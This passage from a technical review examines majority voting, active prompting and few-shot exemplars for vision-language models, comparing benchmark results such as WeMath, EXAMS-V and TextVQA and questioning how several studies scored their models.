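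With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority. Here are two questions that the model answers correctly 40 percent of the time, with ties broken at random:

| Wrong answers | Vote over five samples | Vote over very many samples |
|---|---|---|
| One, at 60 percent | 31.7% correct | Nearly always wrong |
| Four, at 15 percent each | 54.9% correct | Nearly always correct |

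With enough samples, voting settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. If the model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time, a large enough vote will pick the wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a correct answer with a probability of only 0.3 can win if the errors are spread across different answers. It also lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of the method, but this holds only for questions where the correct answer is already the most probable one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a study of small text-only models, found that voting over 64 samples lowered expected accuracy on most of its hard science problems.

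### Voting on visual questions

The first results for images were modest. Awal and colleagues sampled 30 reasoning chains per question from the larger BLIP-2 model, and voting raised its accuracy on A-OKVQA from 47.4 percent with one chain to 54.5 percent. Direct prompting had scored 54.7 percent, so voting only recovered the accuracy lost when the model wrote out its reasoning.

Newer models do somewhat better. Sammani and colleagues sampled ten chains per question from the 13 open models whose single-chain results appear in the section on step-by-step reasoning. These are the average effects of the vote, in points:

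| Benchmark | Compared with one chain | Compared with direct prompting | Models that beat their single chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | +3.3 | +13.2 | 13 of 13 |
| LogicVista | +4.1 | +14.4 | 13 of 13 |
| MMStar | +2.3 | +4.6 | 12 of 13 |
| RealWorldQA | +2.1 | −2.3 | 12 of 13 |
| A-OKVQA | +1.4 | +0.4 | 9 of 9 |
| HallusionBench | +0.5 | +2.4 | 6 of 13 |

On WeMath and LogicVista, most of the gain over direct prompting came from the first chain. On RealWorldQA, voting recovered about half of the average loss from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, but seven models still scored lower than with direct prompting. The worst case was InternVL3.5-4B, which scored 50.2 percent with ten chains and 66.0 percent with direct prompting.

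The small effect on HallusionBench is consistent with how majority voting works. Its questions have yes/no answers, so all the errors on a question are votes for the same wrong answer instead of being spread over several. This may not be the whole explanation, since the content of its questions also differs from that of the other benchmarks.

In *Diversity Matters*, Tong, Hou and colleagues (2026) found gains of a similar size. They took 16 samples per question from seven open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Voting added 2 to 4 points on average with CoT prompting. With direct prompting it often added less than 1 point, because the sampled short answers were mostly identical. They also tried choosing one chain by its style, for example the longest chain or the one that used words such as "alternatively" most often. None of these rules consistently beat a single ordinary chain.

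*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, by Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025), reports larger effects for some models. These are accuracies in percent, with one chain and then with a vote:

| Model | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.7 → 79.6 | 38.1 → 45.2 |
| Mulberry-8B | 62.1 → 70.6 | 39.0 → 40.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 63.0 → 73.5 | 45.2 → 42.9 |
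| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.8 → 84.4 | 61.4 → 62.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.9 → 68.3 | not tested |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not tested | 36.7 → 38.6 |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only about 210 questions per benchmark, which gives each score a standard error of around 3 points. The 10-point gains on MathVista are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain, and most of the MMMU differences could be due to chance. Several of these models date from 2024, and the newer models that Sammani and colleagues tested generally gained less on mathematics from voting.

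Ahmadpour and colleagues also tested 162 questions from MMBench, which mainly measures perception. They argue that voting can't help much there, because if several chains start from the same misreading, the vote will repeat it. Their category results, added together, are slightly better than that for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered 132 questions correctly with direct prompting, 128 with one chain and 140 with a vote. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 128, 138 and 139 correctly.

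### The cost of ten chains

The largest gain in the study by Sammani and colleagues was on WeMath, where Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 35.5 to 64.3 percent. But the model's average time per question, over five benchmarks, also rose from 0.1 seconds with direct prompting to 40.2 seconds with ten chains.

A larger model is often a cheaper way to get the same accuracy. This table compares the four Qwen3-VL models on WeMath:

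| Model | One chain | Seconds | Vote over ten chains | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 55.9% | 4.5 | 64.3% | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 71.6% | 5.9 | 74.3% | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.4% | 5.9 | 76.9% | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.4% | 12.2 | 80.4% | 88.9 |

One chain from the 4B model scores 7 points higher than ten from the 2B model and takes about a seventh of the time. One chain from the 32B model also scores higher than ten from the 8B model and is faster. Voting still makes sense if the larger model doesn't fit in memory, or if the evaluator wants to know how well a particular model can do. The chains are independent, so an evaluator with spare hardware can run them in parallel to get answers sooner, with the same total computation.

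Instead of voting, the model can read several of its own solutions and write a new one, which is called self-aggregation. With four candidate solutions, self-aggregation beat the ten-chain vote by 0.6 to 1.2 points on WeMath for the three larger Qwen3-VL models and took about 30 percent less time. But it can do much worse than voting on perception questions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 63.1 percent on RealWorldQA with self-aggregation and 71.4 percent with a vote.

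### Longer chains or more chains

With a fixed budget, an evaluator can sample more reasoning chains or allow longer ones. Baxevanakis and Yang (2026) compared the two options in *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, their entry to a shared task on visual exam questions. They used EXAMS-V, a multilingual benchmark of school exam questions in which the image contains both the question and its answer options. Its validation set has 4,651 questions.

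These are their results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model:

| Chains | Token limit per chain | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,024 | 77.81 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 81.49 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 81.64 | 14.6 |

Doubling the token limit added 3.7 points, or 171 correct answers. Doubling the number of chains then took almost as much extra time and added 0.15 points, or seven answers, which is within the noise.

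Baxevanakis and Yang attribute the first gain to truncation, because many chains hit the lower limit before reaching an answer letter. They report that all eight chains were unreadable for 18.4 percent of questions at 1,024 tokens and for 2.7 percent at 2,048. The first figure is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 77.81 percent, because the model would have had to answer more than 95 percent of the other questions correctly. Perhaps the score includes some answers they recovered afterwards. The gains by language still support their explanation. English rose by 17.3 points and Chinese by 8.5, while most other languages gained 1 to 3.

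They also found a fix that takes little compute for questions where no chain gave a readable answer. They appended an answer cue to each chain and had the model generate one token, restricted to the letters A to E. This restriction rules out parse failures, though some of the recovered answers will be lucky guesses.

Truncation can reduce accuracy even when every chain yields a readable answer. Sammani and colleagues recovered answers from unfinished chains. Still, for all five models with the relevant figures, ten chains of at most 300 tokens scored lower on WeMath than one chain of at most 1,024. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 63.8 percent with the ten shorter chains and 71.6 percent with the single longer one.

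The sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, had little effect on accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on EXAMS-V varied by only 0.65 points across four temperatures from 0.3 to 0.9. More elaborate ways of choosing among the chains didn't help either. Baxevanakis and Yang had the model grade its own chains, and separately used another model trained to judge reasoning. Compared with a plain vote, these methods changed accuracy by between −0.47 and +0.45 points.

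### The format-matched control

The answers in a vote can come from different prompts. If a new method adds answers in a different format, any gain may come from the format. Zheng and Kurban (2026) demonstrated this in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, using a selection rule they had designed.

Their idea was that an answer based on the image should survive small changes to it, such as a crop, a masked background or a slight rotation. An answer that the model merely guessed from the wording of the question might not. They therefore gave extra weight to answers that the model reached again on altered images. They compared three procedures:

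1. The ordinary vote uses eight chain-of-thought answers on the original image.
2. The new rule uses the same eight answers and adds 24 short answers without reasoning, four for each of six altered images. It then combines the original votes with a weighted measure of how often the model repeats each answer on the altered images.
3. The format-matched control uses the same eight answers and adds 24 short answers on the original image. It counts all 32 answers equally.

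The second and third procedures use the same number of answers in the same formats, but differ in whether the short answers come from altered images and in the weighting that goes with them. If using altered images helps, the new rule should beat the control.

These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Ordinary vote | New rule | Format-matched control |
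|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (300 questions) | 54.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| MATH-Vision | 25.6 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| MMMU | 49.5 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| ViLP | 53.2 | 52.3 | 53.7 |

The new rule's improvement on TextVQA came from adding short answers. It scored 31.8 points higher than the ordinary vote, but the control gained 33.2 points without altering any image. The new rule should have helped most on ViLP, whose questions suggest an answer that the image contradicts, but it scored slightly below the control there.

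For example, suppose five of the eight chains on a question end in a wrong answer and three in the correct one, so the ordinary vote is wrong. If 20 of the 24 short answers are correct and the other four repeat the wrong answer, the correct answer wins the combined vote 23 to 9. The short answers make up three-quarters of the votes, and a vote among them alone would also have picked the correct answer.

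Voting over more chains probably wouldn't have had the same effect. In Zheng and Kurban's tests on TextVQA, the ordinary vote scored 57.0 percent with four chains, slightly more than with eight. They didn't report a vote over 32 chains or over short answers alone, and either would have made the comparison more complete.

The experiment doesn't show that the model saw the text better when it answered briefly. Zheng and Kurban limited each chain to 256 tokens and scored TextVQA by matching strings, so some chains may have ended too early or given the right answer in a longer phrase. The size of the gap makes it likely that the scoring missed correct answers in this way. When Sammani and colleagues recovered missing answers, the same model lost only 4.3 points on RealWorldQA with CoT prompting. LLaVA-OneVision-7B also had a much smaller gap on TextVQA, scoring 78.8 percent with the ordinary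 vote and 81.3 percent with the control.

The new rule did depend on the images. In an earlier run, replacing the altered images with blank ones reduced its TextVQA accuracy from 87.7 to 7.9 percent. But a selection rule can use the image and still choose no better than a simple count of the same kinds of answers. Any study that adds votes in a new format needs to compare its selection rule with such a count before crediting the rule for the gain.

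### When the samples share an error

A model's samples for any one question are independent draws, but their errors can be strongly correlated across a benchmark, because the model gets some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of two-option questions correctly with a single sample. The first has a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and a majority vote over five samples raises its accuracy to 68.3 percent. The second always gets the same 60 percent of questions right, so voting leaves its accuracy at 60 percent.

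Tong and colleagues measured this correlation for each of their models and found that voting gained less when the correlation was higher. Smaller models such as Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave more varied answers and gained more, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-12B gained little. They also give a theorem that if samples are uncorrelated and a single sample beats random guessing, enough votes lead to perfect accuracy. With more than two options, that also requires that no wrong answer be more common than the correct one. Low correlation doesn't guarantee a gain. For example, the even mixture of 60 and 40 percent questions has a correlation of only 0.04, but voting doesn't improve accuracy on it.

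Voting can't correct a misreading that most of the runs share, and shared misreadings are common in visual tasks. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) tested a vote over three runs of Gemini on questions about what a video implies but doesn't show directly. The vote scored 77.38 percent, below the 78.54 percent for a single call. On the questions Gemini got wrong, at least two runs often made the same mistake, such as counting one person twice across two shots.

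Strong models can show the same pattern on text. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), when GPT-5 missed a question on the American law school admission test, it usually gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. Voting corrected 18 of its 1,037 answers and made no correct answers wrong. For a small reasoning model, voting corrected 98 answers but made 58 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 40.

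The EXAMS-V results include a breakdown by how many of the eight chains agreed:

| Chains that agree | Share of questions (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.9 | 90.2 |
| 6 or 7 | 29.3 | 70.9 |
| 5 | 13.7 | 53.5 |
| 4 or fewer | 23.4 | 41.7 |
| No readable chain | 2.7 | not reported |

Baxevanakis and Yang attribute these figures to Qwen3.5-4B, but the figures average about 66 percent overall, which matches their older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Whichever model the figures describe, agreement is a useful sign of correctness, but about one in ten unanimous answers is wrong, and sampling more chains would rarely correct those.

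For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, voting raised accuracy on the mathematics questions from 60 to 69 percent but lowered it on Islamic Studies from 45.8 to 33.7 percent. Islamic Studies has only 83 questions, so the drop amounts to about ten answers. This would be expected if the model lacks the relevant knowledge and tends to repeat the same wrong answer. Baxevanakis and Yang also attribute the model's result in Chinese, where voting scored 2.8 points below direct prompting, to shared errors. That explanation is weaker because a single chain scored 11 points below direct prompting, and voting recovered most of that loss.

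Combining different models can make the errors more varied. When Tong and colleagues pooled answers from four models of similar size, the vote averaged 63.8 percent over six benchmarks, while the best single model averaged 61.3 percent. But a vote over four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL scored 68.8 percent, below the largest model's 69.9 percent, because the weaker models could outvote it. Taking the answer from whichever model's predictions were least spread out raised the score to 71.7 percent. These gains come from a group of models, so they don't count toward the elicitation gap of any one model.

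### Free-text answers that don't match

The vote counts identical answers, which is easy with option letters and harder with free text. Suppose five chains about the location of a photograph return "New York", "New York City", "NYC", "Boston" and "Boston". Three name the same place, but a vote over exact strings returns Boston. Standardizing case and punctuation doesn't help. The evaluator has to merge equivalent answers before counting, and the merging rule must not use the reference answer, or it will leak information about that answer into the vote.

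Wang and colleagues noted from the start that the method needs a fixed set of answers or a way to tell whether two answers agree. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) compares text answers by similarity instead of requiring an exact match, so it can handle long answers, for which ordinary voting gives no result. On short factual answers from TriviaQA, it scored 1.5 to 2.5 points below exact voting, so similarity isn't a better default where exact matching already works.

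### Deciding when to vote

An evaluator could avoid most of the computation self-consistency requires by voting only on questions where it helps. *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), estimates the possible gain using two small text-only models on mathematics problems. A perfect rule for when to vote would reach 109 to 174 percent of the accuracy of always voting over five samples, with 23 to 30 percent of the computation. This is an upper bound on the gain, because the rule requires knowing which questions the vote will get right.

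Finding a usable rule is harder. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two signals that need no answer key: how much the first few samples agreed, and how uncertain the model was about each token. Neither reliably identified the problems worth voting on. In the earlier example with two possible answers, a question the model gets right 60 percent of the time produces the same mix of three-to-two and four-to-one splits as one it gets right 40 percent of the time, so the votes alone don't show whether the leading answer is correct.

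## Worked examples in the prompt and active prompting

Active prompting chooses exemplars by sampling several answers to each question and picking the questions whose answers vary most, since the variation shows that the model is unsure. People solve those questions, and their solutions go into the prompt for every test question. The method raised accuracy on text questions in 2023, but in the main test on images it did no better than randomly chosen exemplars.

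Examples of any kind in the prompt can raise a measured score by 20 points or more. Much of that rise seems to come from showing the model how to write its answer, though recent large models also learn something about the task from the examples.

### Few-shot CoT and Auto-CoT

An exemplar for direct prompting consists of an image, a question and the answer. Few-shot CoT prompting adds written reasoning to each exemplar. The test question follows the exemplars with its answer left out, and the model continues the pattern with no change to its weights.

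An invented exemplar pairs a bar chart of a shop's monthly sales with the question of how many more bicycles the shop sold in May than in April. The reasoning gives the values of the April bar (30) and the May bar (45), then subtracts, and the last line is "15". A model might learn to read off the values before calculating, which could improve its reasoning. It might also learn to end with a bare number, which mainly helps the extraction program. A rise in accuracy could come from either change.

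According to Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, the exemplars in the original few-shot CoT prompts for text-only models were eight questions that researchers had picked at random or made up, with reasoning written by hand.

Auto-CoT needs no handwritten reasoning. It clusters the questions by similarity and takes a representative from each cluster, so that the exemplars cover different types of question. The model then writes the reasoning and answers under a zero-shot CoT prompt. This takes no human time, but nobody checks the answers, so some exemplars may be wrong. Diao and colleagues also note that the method has to go through the test questions in advance.

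### Active prompting step by step

Diao and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Take up to 1,000 training questions without their answers, and have the model answer each one k = 10 times with written reasoning.
2. Calculate how much the ten answers to each question differ.
3. Pick the most uncertain questions, breaking ties at random, and have a person write out the reasoning and the correct answer for each. The number of exemplars was between four and eight, depending on the dataset.
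4. Put these exemplars before every test question. In their main experiments, they also sampled 40 answers per test question and took a vote.

The simplest measure of uncertainty is disagreement. If the k answers include h distinct ones, then

```
u = h / k
```

Suppose a model answers two counting questions ten times each:

```
Question A:  12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 10, 14
             h = 3,  u = 3/10 = 0.3

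Question B:  7, 7, 7, 9, 9, 5, 5, 8, 11, 6
             h = 6,  u = 6/10 = 0.6
```

Active prompting would choose B before A. But disagreement doesn't depend on how often each answer occurs. If a third question, C, got five answers of 12 and five of 15, its disagreement would be only 0.2, although the model is evenly split. Entropy, which Diao and colleagues also tried, does depend on these frequencies. It is the sum of −f ln f over the distinct answers, where f is the share of samples that give a particular answer. Entropy is 0.64 for A, 1.70 for B and 0.69 for C, so C now ranks above A.

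Disagreement works poorly when there are few possible answers. A yes/no question can have at most two different answers, so many questions tie for the highest value. For one such dataset, Diao and colleagues also considered how often each answer appeared. With free-text answers, different wordings of the same answer raise the count.

Neither measure detects questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Ten identical wrong answers give the lowest possible disagreement, 0.1, so active prompting would skip these questions, which voting can't correct either. With images, a question may also score high because its photograph is blurred or its wording is ambiguous, and such a question probably makes a poor exemplar.

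### Gains on text questions

Diao and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of text questions covering arithmetic, common sense and letter manipulation. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two OpenAI models of the time. All the methods except the first include a vote.

| Method | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard few-shot CoT | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Self-consistency, standard exemplars | 67.9 | 79.1 |
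| Newly annotated random exemplars | 71.8 | 79.4 |
| Active prompting, disagreement | 74.9 | 80.9 |
| Active prompting, entropy | 75.3 | 81.6 |

Diao and colleagues report that active prompting beat self-consistency by 7.0 points with text-davinci-002. Random exemplars annotated in the same way account for 3.9 of those points, so choosing exemplars by disagreement added 3.1. With code-davinci-002, this choice added 1.5 points.

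How people write the solutions also affects accuracy. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, active prompting scored 82.2 percent with reasoning written by one of the researchers and 84.0 percent with the dataset's own solutions to the selected questions. That 1.8-point difference is half the 3.6 points that active selection gained over random selection on the same dataset.

A model can score higher with exemplars chosen using another model's uncertainty than with those chosen using its own. GPT-3.5 scored 74.2 percent on GSM8K with the standard exemplars, 77.1 percent with exemplars chosen by the disagreement among its own answers, and 78.7 percent with exemplars chosen by the disagreement among Llama-2-70B's answers. Diao and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty comes from the task, which weakens the case for tailoring exemplars to each model.

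Another weakness is that the most uncertain questions may all be hard for the same reason, in which case one of them would be enough. *The Power of Adaptation* (2024) therefore adds one exemplar at a time and recalculates the model's uncertainty about the remaining questions before choosing the next.

### CAMS and five visual benchmarks

*Tailored Teaching with Balanced Difficulty* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) provides the main test of active prompting on images. It also introduces CAMS, a method that mixes easy and hard exemplars instead of taking only the most uncertain ones.

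CAMS samples ten answers to each training question and calculates disagreement as above. Questions with disagreement over 0.5 count as hard and the rest as easy. A separate language model then rates each question's complexity from its text and a caption of the image. CAMS takes a quarter of its exemplars from each of four groups: hard and complex, hard and simple, easy and complex, and easy and simple. It copies the reasoning and answers from the dataset, so nobody has to write new ones. CAMS uses the same exemplars for every test question in a benchmark.

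Yang and colleagues compared six methods on ScienceQA, A-OKVQA, OK-VQA, VQAv2 and TextVQA. These are the average accuracies over the five benchmarks, in percent:

| Method | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | LLaVA 7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | 41.8 | 22.5 | 18.7 |
| Self-consistency | 53.8 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| Auto-CoT | 54.3 | 40.8 | 39.7 |
| Active prompting | 52.8 | 40.8 | 40.7 |
| Few-shot CoT, random exemplars | 58.4 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
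| CAMS | 60.8 | 42.9 | 43.2 |

Active prompting scored 5.7 points below random exemplars on Llama, 1.3 points below on Qwen, and about the same on LLaVA. Most of the Llama gap comes from ScienceQA, where active prompting scored 40.4 percent and random exemplars scored 60.4 percent.

CAMS had the highest average for all three models and beat random exemplars in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama on TextVQA, where random exemplars scored 65.0 percent and CAMS scored 62.8, but the average lead over random exemplars was only 1.2 to 2.4 points. For Llama, the lead falls from 2.4 points to about 1 without ScienceQA.

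The paper's text reports that CAMS scored "approximately 45.38 points higher" than zero-shot CoT for Llama, but the actual difference is 60.83 − 41.84 = 18.99 points. The 45.38 figure is the relative gain in percent (18.99 / 41.84).

Yang and colleagues ran random exemplar selection five times with different seeds and reported the average. The best and worst runs differed by more than 5 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points if the results are roughly normal. A new selection method could therefore beat the random average by 2 points on one benchmark just because it happened to pick a good set. Winning 14 of 15 comparisons is better evidence than any single lead, although the comparisons aren't independent because the models share benchmarks.

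The study's ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, gives another reason for caution. With Llama, choosing exemplars by uncertainty alone averaged 57.0 percent and choosing by complexity alone averaged 57.4 percent, both below the 58.4 percent for random exemplars. Yang and colleagues conclude that both parts improve accuracy, but they compare against zero-shot CoT rather than random exemplars. The two criteria might still work well together, but if neither helps by itself, luck in the choice of exemplars becomes a more plausible explanation for the final lead.

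The threshold for hard questions is also a problem. With ten samples, a disagreement over 0.5 requires at least six distinct answers, but an A-OKVQA question has only four options. If Yang and colleagues had compared option letters, no question in that benchmark could have counted as hard. They may have compared whole replies instead. In that case, two replies that chose the same option in different words would count as different answers, and both CAMS and active prompting would partly be selecting questions on which the model varied its wording.

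### Checking the scores against other measurements

Many of the scores in this study are too low to measure visual ability. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 1.9 and 4.6 percent on TextVQA under all six methods, although the same model scored above 50 percent in Zheng and Kurban's tests even with their worst-scoring procedure. On VQAv2, it scored 5.2 percent with zero-shot CoT, far below the 24 percent for always answering "yes".

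Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, tested two of the same models on four of the same benchmarks. The table gives percent accuracy without and with exemplars, in that order. The figures from Yang and colleagues are for zero-shot CoT and random exemplars. Huang and colleagues used exemplars without reasoning, and their figures with exemplars are the best results from one, two, four or eight exemplars.

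| Model and benchmark | Yang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TextVQA | 1.9 → 4.3 | 85.4 → 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OK-VQA | 6.9 → 20.9 | 58.7 → 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, A-OKVQA | 39.4 → 71.4 | 88.6 → 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScienceQA | 40.2 → 83.4 | 89.0 → 87.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, TextVQA | 37.5 → 65.0 | 53.9 → 74.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, OK-VQA | 28.7 → 50.9 | 20.1 → 44.0 |
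| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, A-OKVQA | 47.4 → 55.9 | 84.0 → 84.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, ScienceQA | 38.1 → 60.4 | 84.0 → 84.4 |

The studies used different prompts and perhaps different subsets of the questions, so their scores shouldn't match exactly. But a prompt that lowers Qwen's TextVQA score by 80 points can't be a fair test of whether the model can read text in images. On ScienceQA, Yang and colleagues measured a gain of 43 points from exemplars, while Huang and colleagues measured a small loss. The main difference is in the zero-shot score, which was 40.2 percent in Yang's study and 89.0 percent in Huang's.

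Llama's results in the study by Huang and colleagues suggest that exemplars raise measured accuracy by showing the model what form an answer should take. Exemplars raised accuracy by 21 points on TextVQA and 24 on OK-VQA, which were scored by matching strings. The gains were 0.0 and 0.4 points on A-OKVQA and ScienceQA, where GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but on TextVQA a single exemplar raised Llama from 53.9 to 74.5 percent, and seven more didn't raise it further. One exemplar is enough to show that an answer should be short, but it seems unlikely to teach a model to read.

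The prompt template that Yang and colleagues published points the same way. It contains several instructions that could lower the score of a model that follows them:

- The reply must take the form "The answer is ..., because ...". The model therefore commits to its answer before writing any reasoning, so the reasoning can't help it reach that answer. The whole sentence would also fail a string match unless the scorer extracted the answer first.
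- The model must rely only on what is visible in the image. OK-VQA was designed around facts that the image doesn't show.
- If the image doesn't contain enough information, the model must reply "insufficient information", which earns no credit on these benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues describe their zero-shot CoT baseline as using only "Let's think step by step", with no mention of an answer format. Its long replies would be the hardest to match against a one-word reference. Self-consistency raised Qwen's score on ScienceQA from 40.2 to 74.7 percent, far more than the few points that voting over several replies usually adds. Voting could have this effect if many single replies had no readable answer, since a few readable ones out of several would be enough to decide the vote.

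Format and scoring probably explain most of the gap between zero-shot CoT and the few-shot methods, as well as Qwen's low scores throughout. This is an inference from the template and the scores, and it leaves some results unexplained. Llama scored 62.8 percent on TextVQA with CAMS, so the scorer must have parsed most of that model's replies. Parse rates for each model and method, or a second scoring of the saved outputs, would show whether the explanation is right.

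The template also points to a possible problem with the complexity ratings. The question in its exemplar is about an ocean food web, but the caption is "A painting of a penguin on a wall." The models' prompts contained images instead of captions, but the complexity scorer uses captions, so such errors could affect which exemplars CAMS selects.

### Exemplars that mainly teach the format

Awal and colleagues had already separated answer format from ability in 2023. They gave most of their models text-only exemplars (questions and answers without images). For each test question, they picked related exemplars from the training set but avoided very similar ones. Only OpenFlamingo got exemplars with images, because the other models didn't benefit from them in early tests.

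These are the changes in A-OKVQA accuracy from adding exemplars, in points, without and with their answer-extraction step:

| Model | String matching alone | After answer extraction |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with Flan-T5 | −0.12 | −2.86 |
| BLIP-2 with OPT | +0.26 | −6.80 |
| LLaVA 13B | +7.87 | −4.84 |
| Kosmos-2 | +16.34 | +0.47 |
| OpenFlamingo (exemplars with images) | +11.01 | +5.25 |

Exemplars raised the scores of LLaVA and Kosmos-2 a great deal, but only because they made the replies shorter. When the scorer extracted answers from long replies, Kosmos-2's gain almost disappeared and LLaVA did worse with exemplars than without them. OpenFlamingo kept about half of its gain, perhaps because its exemplars included images, or because its developers had trained it on sequences of images and text. With CoT prompting, exemplars still added about 2 points for LLaVA and BLIP-2 after extraction,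 so the reasoning in them may have helped.

Huang and colleagues found signs of the same thing in later models by taking exemplars from a different dataset. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 54.1 percent on OK-VQA without exemplars, 59.1 percent with 32 OK-VQA exemplars chosen for their similarity to each test question, and 48.6 percent with 32 chosen the same way from TextVQA. Both sets contain correct answers to questions about images, but only the OK-VQA exemplars show how people answer OK-VQA questions.

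They also checked whether the quality of the reasoning in the exemplars matters. For models trained to reason, they removed exemplars with wrong answers, rewrote the reasoning using the dataset's explanations, or did both. For four of the five models, none of these changes affected accuracy by more than 2.5 points on any of three benchmarks. If the models were learning how to solve the problems from the exemplars, correct reasoning should have helped more.

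The form of the exemplars mattered more than their correctness. LLaVA-CoT, a version of Llama 3.2 trained to reason before answering, scored 56.3 percent without exemplars on M³CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions. Its score fell to 42.3 percent with eight exemplars that gave only answers, and to 51.0 percent with eight that included reasoning in the model's own format. Exemplars with only short answers may therefore suppress the reasoning that the rest of the prompt is meant to elicit.

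These effects may be weak because models make little use of the images in exemplars. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) found that seven models relied mainly on the text when captioning images. It also found that training a model to follow instructions can make it rely less on exemplars.

### Exemplars that change how a model uses the image

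*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that exemplars can teach more than format. The study used 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones, such as a peacock with three legs or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Questions covered colours, shapes, directions, positions and the number of legs. The answer format was the same for both kinds of picture, so if exemplars taught only format, accuracy should rise about equally on both.

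With 16 exemplars, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 points on the altered pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. Qwen3-VL-32B gained 15.1 points on the altered pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. Its accuracy at counting legs on altered animals rose from 4.2 to 35.8 percent. In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, CoT prompting had hardly helped on questions like these, where the picture contradicts what is usually true.

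Wang and colleagues then changed the content of the exemplars to find out what the model was learning from them. These are Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracies on leg counting, over ordinary and altered animals together:

| Sixteen exemplars | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 32.1 |
| Counting legs | 54.4 |
| Counting legs, with blank images | 28.4 |
| Counting drawn shapes | 43.5 |
| Naming animals' colours | 34.6 |
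| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2 |

Using blank images kept the prompt's format and approximate length but eliminated the gain, so the model must have been using the pictures. The leg-counting exemplars included altered animals, which may simply have warned the model to expect odd ones. Exemplars with drawn shapes gave no such warning but still produced about half of the gain, so the reminder to count seems to matter too.

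What a model learns from exemplars depends on its size. On simple pictures, 32 exemplars with shuffled answers lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B from 81.1 to 57.5 percent, but that of the 2B model only from 63.7 to 63.4 percent. The larger model had been learning from the pairing of image and answer, while the smaller one had made little use of it. This fits the weak results in the older studies, most of which used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

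Exemplars don't seem to add abilities that a model lacks. In a task that involved counting 8 to 16 simple shapes, they raised accuracy for some totals and lowered it for others. They can also greatly reduce the accuracy of small models. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy at counting circles in simple pictures fell from 95.0 percent without exemplars to 23.3 percent with 16. The model may have stopped putting its answers in curly brackets, which the scoring rule requires, although Wang and colleagues suggest that long prompts may be the cause.

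The choice of exemplars also made a large difference here. Over ten sets of 16 exemplars, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on leg counting averaged 53.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Some of that variation is noise from sampling the answers, but a study with a single set of exemplars could easily have reported a much larger gain or almost none.

If exemplar sets differ this much, a good selection method should help, and the best evidence for one comes from choosing different exemplars for each test question. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), exemplars similar to the test question beat random ones in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, by about 4 points on average on the visual part. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that, across eleven models, exemplars helped most when they were constructed the same way as the test question. CAMS and active prompting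 can't adapt this way because they use one fixed set for the whole benchmark. However, Huang and colleagues found that similar exemplars did worse than random ones for LLaVA-CoT, possibly because questions that look alike can need different reasoning.

### Labelled data and fair comparisons

Exemplars with human-checked answers give the model information that zero-shot prompts don't include. They usually come from the benchmark's own training set, so they show how long its answers are, which words its annotators prefer and how common each answer is. If most of the exemplars have the answer "yes", the model may copy that answer. Wang and colleagues avoided this by balancing the answers in each set of exemplars.

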